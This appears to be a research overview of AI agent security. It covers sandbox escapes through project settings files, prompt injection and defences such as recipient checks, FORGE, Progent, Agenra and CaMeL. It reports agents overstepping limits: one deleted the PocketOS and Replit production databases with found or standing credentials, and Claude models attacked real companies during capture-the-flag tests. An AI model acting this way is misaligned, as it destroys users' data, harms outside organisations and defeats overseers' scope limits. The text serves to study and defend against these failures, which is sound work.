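*Environment Steering* (2026) derives rules about recipients from the user's task. Before a tool sends data or money to an outside party, the system compares the recipient or account with the one the user named. If the user named their accountant, an email to anyone else fails, whatever it contains. The paper argues that this check is enough to keep private data from an attacker when the task names the destination. It recommends guarding every tool that can send to an outside party, including tools the task doesn't require, because an injected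 instruction could make the agent use any of them. Restricting where the agent may read adds no protection against such leaks and blocks legitimate work.

The check has to work on specific accounts and addresses, because a rule that accepted any recipient at an approved domain would have allowed the Cowork upload. The check doesn't limit what the agent sends to the right person, so an agent could still email the accountant the wrong file. Users also don't always name a recipient. If the user asks the agent to send the report to whoever requested it last week, the agent has to find the address in the user's inbox, and anyone can send a message there.

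## What harm can an agent do without leaving its sandbox?

An agent can do harm while its sandbox works as intended. For example, it can send data over an approved connection, write a file that a trusted program later runs, delete a database with a valid access token, or attack a company it can reach but has no permission to test.

### Files that other programs run

A coding agent's sandbox usually lets the agent write inside the project folder and protects the rest of the computer. This isn't enough protection because many project files hold instructions for other programs. For example, a code editor reads settings that determine how it builds and tests the project, and Git reads settings that can make it start other programs. The editor and its extensions often run outside the sandbox, with all of the user's permissions.

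In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe seven ways around the boundaries of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They work for Pillar Security, which sells a product for monitoring this kind of problem. But the affected companies fixed five of the flaws, and Google classed the other two as valid.

| Class of flaw | Findings | Agents | Response |
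| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Project settings that act as code | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) | Cursor fixed its three, two of them in version 3.0.0; Google downgraded the fourth |
| Background service outside the sandbox | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |
| Allowlist that trusted a command's name | 1 | Codex | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Sandbox that permitted everything not on a denylist | 1 | Antigravity | Google downgraded it |

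In the four findings about project settings, the agent wrote only where the sandbox allowed it to. A program outside the sandbox later treated what the agent had written as trusted and ran it. Cohen and colleagues say that "almost every case" followed this pattern, which seems slightly overstated. With the background service, for instance, the agent could use Docker to do things it couldn't do itself.

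A sandbox restricts a process and the processes it starts, but not what other programs do with the files it writes. When the agent writes a file, the kernel checks whether the agent may write to that path. When the user's editor reads the file an hour later, the kernel checks the editor, which may read the project and start any program that the user could start. Both checks are correct, but an ordinary file doesn't carry the restrictions of the process that wrote it, so the second check doesn't take the agent's restrictions into account. The editor becomes a confused deputy, using the user's authority on behalf of whoever influenced the agent.

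The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch the two Antigravity flaws. Google considered them hard to exploit because the developer must trust a malicious project or fall for some other trick. Pillar replied that developers take this risk every day. The attack does need the developer's help, but opening a stranger's project is such ordinary work that this isn't much of an obstacle.

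Claude Code had a related problem with files from strangers. A project's settings can define a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code used to read these settings at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so a hook in a downloaded project could run before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic received reports of three such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. It fixed them by making Claude Code wait for consent before it reads or runs anything in a project's configuration.

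That fix works when the malicious settings arrive with the project. It helps less if the agent changes the settings after the user has accepted the folder. For that case, Cohen and colleagues recommend that the agent ask before it creates or changes any file that makes the host run something. They also recommend running helper programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible. Asking first requires a list of sensitive files, which, like any denylist, can miss some. One of the Cursor flaws arose because the sandbox's rules identified Git's data by its usual path, but Git can keep that data elsewhere.

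Running the helpers inside the sandbox is a more general solution, but it only postpones the problem. A coding agent's main output is code, and eventually someone runs that code on a company's servers with access to the company's data. The code can't be completely confined if anyone is going to use it, so somebody has to review it before it leaves the sandbox.

### A valid token and a deleted database

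On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. This was the live database that customers depended on, hosted by the cloud provider Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds.

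Crane had given the agent a routine task in staging, a practice environment separate from the live system. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) explains that the agent ran into a credential mismatch. Instead of asking Crane, it looked for a fix, found an access token for Railway in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a volume, the virtual disk that held the production database. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

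Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was valid, so Railway's API carried out the request just as it would have for a deployment script. A request to delete a staging volume would have differed only in the volume's identifier, which doesn't show whether a business depends on the volume. An egress allowlist wouldn't have blocked the request if the agent needed access to Railway for its staging work.

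Several fairly simple measures would have prevented the loss or reduced it:

- **A narrower token.** The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offers tokens for a single project or even a single environment, and a token for staging could not have deleted the production volume. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's own process made the broad token the easiest one to create.
- **A file limit.** The agent could not have used a token that it could not read.
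- **A delay.** Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces the same 48-hour period for the API.

Railway recovered all the data. Crane had reported that the backups were gone too, but according to Abdelwahab the deletion only made them look unavailable. Abdelwahab writes that, with the delay in place, "this issue can't happen moving forward". The delay does prevent instant, permanent loss, but an agent with the same token could presumably still take a live database offline, and the company would have to notice within two days to restore it. A delay also doesn't prevent disclosure, such as the upload in the Cowork case.

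An earlier case shows that telling an agent not to do something may not stop it if it still has permission to do it. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, according to Fortune (2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin's project was in a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production systems. But the agent could still write to the live database, so the freeze depended on the agent complying. Removing its write permission during the freeze would have prevented the deletion.

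Companies sometimes disagree about whether to blame the agent or its permissions. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that this interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the disruption was extremely limited and caused by a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool could have had the same problem. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but Gizmodo reports that the engineer working with it this time had broader permissions.

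Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the outage. But the broad role doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete the environment, and a careful engineer with the same role might not have done so. An overly broad permission is more dangerous when an agent has it, because the agent may use parts of it that nobody expected it to need.

One way to narrow a permission is to separate deleting from writing. For folders that users share with Claude Cowork, Anthropic offers a setting that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. This prevents the simplest accidents, although an agent that can overwrite a file can presumably still destroy its contents.

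### Reaching a system without permission to use it

Railway's API treated a valid token as permission. In several security tests, Claude models treated a working network connection in much the same way.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information called the flag. A fourth incident came to light in August. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack.

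One exercise asked Claude Opus 4.7 to find a user's name in the chat application of a fictional company. In one run, after more than 1,800 unsuccessful actions, the model searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded the email addresses of the company's users, read private data and deleted a user's account. Three other runs of the exercise also led to attacks on the company.

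In its September assessment, Anthropic paused the recorded run at various points and asked Opus 4.7 about its situation. The model answered that the company was real 89% of the time, but also that the model itself had authorisation 75% of the time. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and the names matched. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, the model always conceded that it had none.

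The researchers then replayed part of the run with extra information added.

| Information added | Replays with any action against the company | Replays with changes, scans or attempts to get past the login |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A domain record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

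Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. This suggests that a clear statement of scope in the original prompt would have helped, as Anthropic also believes. It doesn't show that this would have been enough, because the researchers placed the note immediately before the attack.

Results from another incident suggest that a model can become less likely to follow an instruction after only a few turns. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic replayed this run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in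 only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. These runs lasted hundreds or thousands of actions, so an instruction given at the start would have been much further back.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed the systems were simulated. In September, it withdrew much of this explanation. Mythos 5 had called its surroundings a simulation throughout, but when other copies of the model saw each piece of the same evidence separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. The replays only approximate the original conditions, and other language models graded most of the answers, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact percentages.

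Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but an agent that is supposed to have internet access can't be isolated this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

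### Turning a scope into rules

An instruction such as "attack only the practice server" constrains an agent only if the model follows it. To enforce it whatever the model outputs, someone has to translate it into identities, network routes and permissions.

In this case, "the practice server" has to be identified specifically, such as by a particular machine at a particular address, because a company's name may match more than one organisation. The network must then let the agent reach only that machine. The agent's credentials must work only on that machine, and its permissions must cover only the actions the test requires.

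*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* proposes writing all this down in a signed list that software can read, and checking each action against it. An action goes ahead only if it meets four conditions:

1. The action is of a permitted kind.
2. The resource it affects is on the list.
3. Its estimated risk is below a fixed threshold.
4. The authorisation is still valid.

A working connection is not one of these conditions. The real company's address would not have been on the list for Opus 4.7's exercise, so the check would have refused the attack even with the connection open. The paper therefore recommends keeping the check separate from the isolation, so that a mistake in one doesn't disable the other. It also states that "'No internet access' is not a control," and so recommends measuring which systems a test environment can reach, before and during each run.

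The first condition matters for resources such as PyPI, which must be on the list if an exercise requires Python packages, even though the agent should never publish a package there.

Having a credential isn't one of the conditions either. The paper discusses three cases from May 2026 in which Google's Gemini entered real organisations' systems during a test, once with a guessed password and twice with credentials it had found in public code. Google said the model stopped each time, but by then it had gained access. A check on the target before the login would have come early enough to prevent access.

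The paper also recommends giving agents an approved way to give up, and Anthropic's experiments support this. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into an outside organisation's system. In a replay of a different incident, Anthropic gave an internal research model a working way to end the task without a penalty. The model stopped every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone offline.

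The proposed check is still untested, and the paper offers it as a set of hypotheses for future experiments. It also suits security tests better than ordinary work, because a tester knows in advance which machines the agent should attack, while a user who asks an agent to fix a website may not know which systems the repair involves.

### When the user gives the harmful instruction

A perfect translation of the user's request helps only if the request reflects what the user wants. It did not in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, in which Claude Code leaked an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The employee had received what looked like an ordinary email from a colleague, asking for help running something and including a prompt ready to paste. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

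All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such tricks succeed in general. But a better check on intent would not have helped, because a monitor that relies on the text can't distinguish a deceived employee from a well-informed one who pastes the same text.

The file and network limits that would have stopped the leak work for both employees, regardless of what the user intends. This helps when the user's own words are the attack, but it is a drawback when an email may go to the accountant and not to a stranger.

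These limits can also block legitimate work. An agent that deploys software may need cloud credentials, so it couldn't do its job if they were hidden. Giving it a short-lived token with narrow permissions at least limits the damage it could do.

The prompt remained a risk after the exercise. When employees shared it on Anthropic's internal Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack and might follow the prompt. The team added a distinctive string of text to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

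## What can policy languages for agents express?

Before software can enforce a limit such as "send the report only to my accountant", someone must restate it in a policy language, a formal notation for what an agent may do and under what conditions. The rules can use only the facts that the monitor supplies. In the simplest languages, rules can refer only to the current tool call. Other languages also let rules refer to earlier events, or to individual records and fields in a company's data.

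### Rules about a single call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a language of the simplest kind. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for when Progent blocks a call. Conditions can compare values, look for a value in a list, or match a text pattern. The fallback can end the run, ask the user, or return a message to the agent.

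Suppose an agent has an email tool with separate arguments for the recipient, the text and the attachment. A rule for the quarterly report might be:

```
allow send_email
  when { to == "accountant@example.com" and attachment == "report.pdf" },
  fallback return "Not allowed"
```

Two calls then have different results:

1. The agent calls the tool with the accountant's address and the report. Progent looks at forbid rules first and finds none. Both conditions of the allow rule hold, so the call goes ahead unchanged.
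2. The agent reads the web page with hidden instructions and calls the tool with the stranger's address. The first condition fails. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so it returns a default message that repeats the user's task and suggests trying something else. (A rule's own fallback takes effect only if it is a forbid rule.)

The check doesn't depend on whether the agent noticed the attack. But it works only because the tool has a separate argument for the recipient and the rule's author knew the right address.

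Few users would write such rules for every task, so in Progent a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Because an attacker's text may influence those changes, Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true. If the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

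AgentDojo is a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which tool results contain planted instructions. Progent reduced the attacks' success rate on it from 39.9% to 1.0%, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, a similar benchmark, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, however, Progent automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore contributed nothing to these figures, which measure how well GPT-4o wrote the policies.

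On AgentDojo, the first policy reduced attack success to 2.5% without any changes, and having a person review the policies reduced it to zero. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have few questions to answer.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only the tool calls the task requires. For instance, if a user asks an agent to buy a guitar, a seller's hidden text may lead the agent to choose that seller's guitar over a better one.

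### Rules about earlier events

Some policies can't be stated as fixed rules about single calls. For example, a policy might let an agent publish code only if a security scan has passed since the last edit. The publishing call can be identical whether or not the scan took place, so by the earlier argument about observations, a rule that depends only on this call can't allow it in one case and block it in the other.

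Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, enforce such policies with a monitor called FORGE. It records messages, tool calls and tool results in a graph, with a link from each event to the later events it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. This simplified policy restricts confidential messages:

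```
Untrusted(e) :- FromWeb(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Untrusted(d).
Deny(a) :- SendsOutside(a), Untrusted(a), Confidential(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line marks anything from the web as untrusted. The second is recursive, so it extends the mark to everything that depends on untrusted content, through any number of steps and agents. The third blocks an action that would send confidential data outside the organisation if untrusted content may have influenced that action. Two more rules, similar to the first two, would define `Confidential`.

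Before each action, FORGE derives every fact that follows from the policy and the graph. If those facts include a denial, FORGE blocks the action, even if another rule allows it. If no rule applies, it uses a default decision. Datalog evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts, so FORGE always reaches a decision. In one test with 32 agents running at once, the median decision took under a millisecond.

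The three-line policy would stop the email to the stranger, but also some emails to the accountant. FORGE treats everything a model writes as dependent on the whole conversation the model received. If the agent had first looked up a tax deadline on a harmless web page, the policy would block the report to the accountant too. Leaving out some of these dependencies would reduce such mistakes, but FORGE could then miss real influence.

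Palumbo and colleagues wrote a more precise policy for AgentDojo that checks whether the user asked for an action's effect and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. They compared it with a stricter policy that blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted content. All the agents in the table used GPT-4o and received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

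| Added defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| List of permitted tool names | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with the stricter policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with the more precise policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Agents complete almost twice as many tasks under the more precise policy, at nearly the same level of safety. But the policy still blocks about a quarter of the tasks they complete without it. These rates aren't directly comparable with Progent's, because 39.9% of attacks on GPT-4o without any defence succeeded in one study and 25.2% in the other.

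FORGE can also help agents complete tasks, because it explains each refusal and the agent can then correct its mistake. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, by translating an airline's and a retailer's written policies into Datalog. Average task success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. The translation is only approximate. One rule requires the customer's confirmation before a booking changes, but any earlier confirmation in the conversation satisfies it, so agreement to one change could count for another.

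Another test involved MALADE, a system of several agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. Each agent session needed a supervisor's approval before it could read the US government's drug-label data, and the user also needed the right role. In 15 runs without FORGE, the agents read the data 40 times without approval. With FORGE they never did, and they answered all 15 questions correctly either way. Approval from one session didn't carry over to the next, which a rule based only on the agent's name couldn't ensure. The average run took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 without it, because agents often tried to read the data before asking for approval.

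Datalog can't determine what a sentence means. In a test with OpenClaw, a manager's agent could ask when someone was free but was not supposed to learn why they were busy. FORGE had to use a language model to judge whether each reply revealed a reason. Datalog then applied the model's judgment reliably, but Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the judgment could be wrong.

### Permissions that run out

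"Send the report at most once" is another policy that depends on history, because the first and second sends may be identical calls. Progent's model could withdraw the permission after the first email, but the Progent paper lists sending an email among the actions that don't prompt a policy change. Agenra checks each tool's declared effects and counts uses directly.

In the main example in *Agenra*, an agent must remove the private fields from a report, look up Alice's address and send her the result once. The policy combines three restrictions:

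- The permission to send has a quota of one. Agenra deducts it before the email tool runs, so a failed attempt also uses it up.
- The recipient's address is a placeholder that only one particular directory lookup can fill. If a later lookup returns a different address, the placeholder becomes invalid for the rest of the task.
- The body of the email must come from the tool that removes private fields. The same text from another tool doesn't qualify.

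The placeholder would also help with the accountant's email. A user could refer to "my accountant" without giving an address, and a web page couldn't supply a different one. But Agenra trusts the directory, so it would approve an email to an attacker who had changed the accountant's entry to their own address.

The third restriction checks only which tool produced the body, so an agent could run an attacker's text through the privacy tool and send the result to Alice. An extra rule about the tool's input prevents this, but Agenra can't detect when a policy lacks a needed rule.

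Quotas also make policies harder to change safely. Suppose one permission lets an agent delete file B once, a second lets it delete file A once, and Agenra always uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. Now a developer extends the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A uses up this permission, and the second doesn't cover B, so the agent can't delete B afterward. But it can now delete A twice, which the original policy didn't allow. In Progent, allowing more calls never blocks a call that was already allowed.

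A better rule for choosing which permission to use can't always prevent this. Suppose one permission lets the agent delete A or B, another lets it delete A or C, and each works once. When the agent deletes A, the monitor must use up one of the permissions before it sees whether the next request is for B or C. The remaining permission covers only one of them, so the agent may be blocked from deleting the one it needs.

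Agenra therefore includes a checker for policy changes. In a test with 51 changes, it certified all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the email quota to two preserves every workflow but also allows a second email.

The tests with live agents show less benefit. Under fixed attacks, an agent using the Qwen model sent the private report in 15 of 20 runs without a guard and in none with Agenra. But a simpler, hand-written guard did equally well, and the agent completed only 5 of the 20 tasks in each condition.

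### Records, fields and an owner's ceiling

The rules described so far restrict what an agent does, but companies also need to restrict what it reads. An agent that summarises one project's issues may hold a credential for every project, and even an issue it is supposed to read may contain a password. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, a monitor between the agent and a company's services. They work for the data company Redpanda, which uses a fuller version of the system in production.

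A component called a connector translates each tool call into a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource, and translates the service's response into records and fields. Rules can refer to all of these. The rules are written in Cedar, Amazon's authorisation language, with additions for changing requests and responses.

The data owner writes a policy that limits what any agent may do. A second policy, for a particular agent, can only add restrictions. Together, the policies permit a call, deny it, or hold it for an outside decision. When they permit a call, the monitor can still narrow the query, remove records and fields from the response, and mask sensitive text before anything reaches the model.

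Millstone and colleagues tested this on 71 tasks with imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. They counted a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change occurred. Across four models, all given written instructions about handling data, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. When each family of related tasks was weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

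The written instructions did much less by themselves. They mostly kept the models from repeating protected data they had read. The share of answers that revealed an exact protected value fell from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the instructions.

The monitor also reduced the share of completed requests from 79.1% to 60.9%. Many requests called for something forbidden, so the share of trials in which agents did the permitted work without a security failure rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. Only 5 of the 71 tasks required no intervention, so the experiment can't show how often the monitor would interfere with ordinary work.

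In a further test with one model, fewer trials had failures when the rules could control data in finer detail. With rules about whole records, 46.7% of trials had no failure. Removing individual fields raised this to 69.4%, and masking fields and restricting which ones the agent could change raised it to 88.6%. Masking patterns inside free text raised it to 100%, though pattern matching can miss secrets in other data.

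Hiding a value doesn't always keep it secret. Four answers contained a protected email address that the model never received but worked out from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent filtered records by a hidden email field and learned about its contents from the number of matches. A rule that only removes the field from the response can't prevent this, but a monitor could limit such queries.

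The method also requires a description of the fields in each tool's response, and most tools don't provide one. Millstone and colleagues cite a survey in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers declared the structure of their output. Someone would have to write and maintain descriptions for the rest.

### What the proofs cover

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system for running agents in virtual machines whose memory the cloud provider can't read. An Omega rule can refer to a server, a function, an argument's value and the number of earlier calls, and it can require the user's approval. Like Cedar, Omega provides a link to established authorisation systems. It compiles its rules into Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine. This lets it reuse existing software, but the harness still has to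 supply the facts about the agent's actions.

Bodea and colleagues also provide a formal proof, but it concerns attestation (how a user verifies which software produced a result), not whether the policies prevent harm. The other systems' guarantees are also narrower than terms like "verified" may suggest.

| System | Proved or guaranteed by design | Tested on | What must be trusted |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
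| Progent | Allowed calls can only shrink without approval | AgentDojo and ASB | The user's request, whoever approves expansions, and the tools |
| FORGE | No denied action takes effect, if FORGE intercepts every action and records events correctly | AgentDojo, τ²-Bench, MALADE and smaller cases | The policy, the recording software, and any model or scanner that a rule consults |
| Agenra | Quotas hold, arguments come from the required tools, and certified changes preserve workflows | 51 policy changes and small agent trials | Tool declarations, the directory, and the Python code around the verified core |
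| Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement | An agent's policy can't exceed the owner's, and rule order doesn't matter | 71 tasks on imitation services | The connector, the agent's identity, and the owner's policy |
| Omega | A user can verify the software that produced a result | MCPSecBench, for its policies | The hardware, Omega's own software, and the policy |

The proofs also apply to designs that the tested code may not fully implement. Omega's design uses hardware privilege levels to keep agents away from the policy engine, but the prototype lacks this isolation. In Agenra, the core that decides on each call is verified in Lean, but Python code translates the policy and passes the call to the tool. The proof also assumes that the agent submits one call at a time.

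### When the only tool is a shell

A policy language can be only as precise as the tools it governs. A rule for an email tool can check the recipient, body and attachment, but a rule for a shell tool can check only the string passed to its one action, "run". When an agent sends email through the shell, that string may not contain the recipient's address, as with the mail program in the first section.

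Progent can match a command against a pattern, and its solver can prove that a new pattern permits fewer strings. But as with command allowlists, a pattern that permits fewer strings doesn't necessarily permit fewer effects. In Agenra, an accurate declaration for a shell would have to include everything the sandbox permits. A connector for Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement would have to work out which resources a command affects. ShellPlan does something similar, but only for a short list of utilities.

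FORGE's rule about publishing code has the same weakness. In a test, a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor added a search feature with a security flaw and then tried to publish it. FORGE blocked the attempt until the agent had run a scan, fixed the flaw and passed a second scan. But FORGE recognised the attempt by finding the name of the publishing command in the text of the agent's shell command. If the agent had run a script that published the code, the shell command would contain only the script's name, and the rule would presumably not apply. Palumbo and colleagues state that prompt injection can't bypass these checks. That seems right for the record of scans, but not for the step that recognises publishing.

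### Narrow tools and the work they permit

Developers could replace the shell with a set of narrow tools, but agents may then complete less work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that agents with a terminal did better on business tasks than agents with a separate tool for each operation. To find out why, the researchers tested another agent with one general tool for sending web requests but no shell or file access. This agent closed nearly all of the gap and sometimes matched or beat the terminal agent.

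Most of the shell's advantage on these tasks therefore came from being able to send any request, not from the shell itself. This is encouraging for policy languages, because it is easier to write rules about a web request, which has a method, an address and a body, than about a shell command. But whoever writes the rules still has to know what each address does, and the experiment measured completed work, not safety.

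Another compromise is to let the model write a short program that can call only approved tools. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compares this interface with four others. The program can use loops and parallel steps, but it runs without a shell and can affect the outside world only through the approved tools. A monitor could check each call separately.

| Interface | What a rule can refer to | Work it permits |
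| :- | :- | :- |
| Separate typed tools | The operation and each argument | Listed operations, one call at a time |
| Program restricted to typed tools | The operation and each argument, for every call in the program | Listed operations in any combination |
| General web-request tool | The method, address and body | Any request the service accepts |
| Shell | One string | Anything the sandbox permits |

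Typed tools don't guarantee correct actions, and neither does LACUNA's typed code. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that several permitted calls can together produce a forbidden result.

A stricter policy does not necessarily block a larger share of useful work. *Ajar* (2026) measures how many unnecessary calls a defence allows, weighted by the harm they could do, and how many necessary calls it allows. On AgentDojo, two defences differed by less than 0.009 on the first measure, which ranges from 0 to 1, but by 37 percentage points in the share of harmless tasks that agents completed. Developers who compare policies only by strictness could therefore choose one that blocks far more legitimate work for almost no gain in safety.

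An office assistant can probably do most of its work with typed tools for email, calendars and documents. A coding agent is harder to limit to such tools because it has to run the code it writes. Its developer could replace the shell with a tool that only runs a named test file. A rule could then control which tests the agent runs but not what those tests do, the same limitation as in ShellPlan.

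## Does tracking where data came from close the gap?

Rules about tools and arguments can limit what an agent reads and where it sends messages, but most don't follow the data in between. Information flow control follows the data by attaching labels to it, updating them when a program copies or combines the data, and checking them before an action takes effect. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to Denning's 1976 work. FORGE uses a simple version of information flow control when it marks untrusted and confidential events.

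### Two labels and two rules

A label usually has two parts. The integrity part records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and the confidentiality part lists who may read it. When an agent derives something from two sources, the result is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and only people on both sources' reader lists may read it.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two basic rules for tool calls:

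- **Trusted action:** the agent may do something consequential only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people on that data's list of readers.

A tool that sends data needs to satisfy only one of the two rules. If only trusted data influenced the decision, the system assumes the user wanted to release the information.

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a tax deadline online and email the quarterly report to the accountant. The web page the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to send the report to a stranger.

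| What the agent reads | Label of that data | Label of the whole conversation afterwards |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The user's request | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read |
| The quarterly report | Trusted; user and accountant | Trusted; user and accountant |
| The web page | Untrusted; anyone may read | Untrusted; user and accountant |

If the agent now tries to email the stranger, the email satisfies neither rule, because untrusted text may have influenced the decision and the stranger isn't a reader. An email to the accountant satisfies the permitted-flow rule. The policy lets the agent read the report, open web pages and send email, and blocks only the combination that would send the report to the wrong person. FORGE's three-line policy blocks both emails, because it doesn't record who may read the data.

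The labels work here only because somebody listed the accountant as a reader. The rules would not stop the web page from making the agent send the accountant something misleading. If the agent had never opened the page, the trusted-action rule would allow an email to an address the model got wrong. Kim and colleagues note that a stricter policy can check the readers even when everything is trusted, but that this may lead to more approval requests.

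### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, builds these checks into the agent. It extends the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023 (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). In that pattern, a privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass along without reading their contents. An attacker therefore can't choose the agent's actions, but can still corrupt an answer, such as an email address that the quarantined model extracts from a document.

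CaMeL adds a way to check those answers. The privileged model first writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. If the user asks the agent to send the report to the accountant whose address is in the latest email, the program might be:

```
email = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address", email)
send_email(to=address, attachment="report.pdf")
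```

CaMeL's own interpreter then runs the program. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, every value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers. The record for `address` shows that it came from `email`, and so from whoever wrote that email. Hidden instructions in the email could change the address but couldn't add a step to the program. Before the last line takes effect, a policy checks whether the user trusts the address, and if not, the system can ask the user.

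This is very secure, but it prevents a lot of useful work. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, adapted CaMeL's published code and ran it on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. In the same comparison, Progent completed 59 tasks but let through at least 20 attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes.

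Some tasks don't suit CaMeL because the privileged model has to plan before it sees any data. The program it writes can contain branches, but it can't plan how to do everything on a to-do list it hasn't read. People also have to write and maintain the policies, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this well.

Two successors address other weaknesses. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking misses some indirect ways for a secret to affect public data. They designed a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that its labels account for such influence, except for what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. Their agent resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks turned off.

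CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any of it runs. If a company's policy requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after hours of analysis. CaMeLoT examines every path through the program in advance and returns any forbidden one to the model, which can then repair the plan. It handles loops approximately, so it may reject some safe plans.

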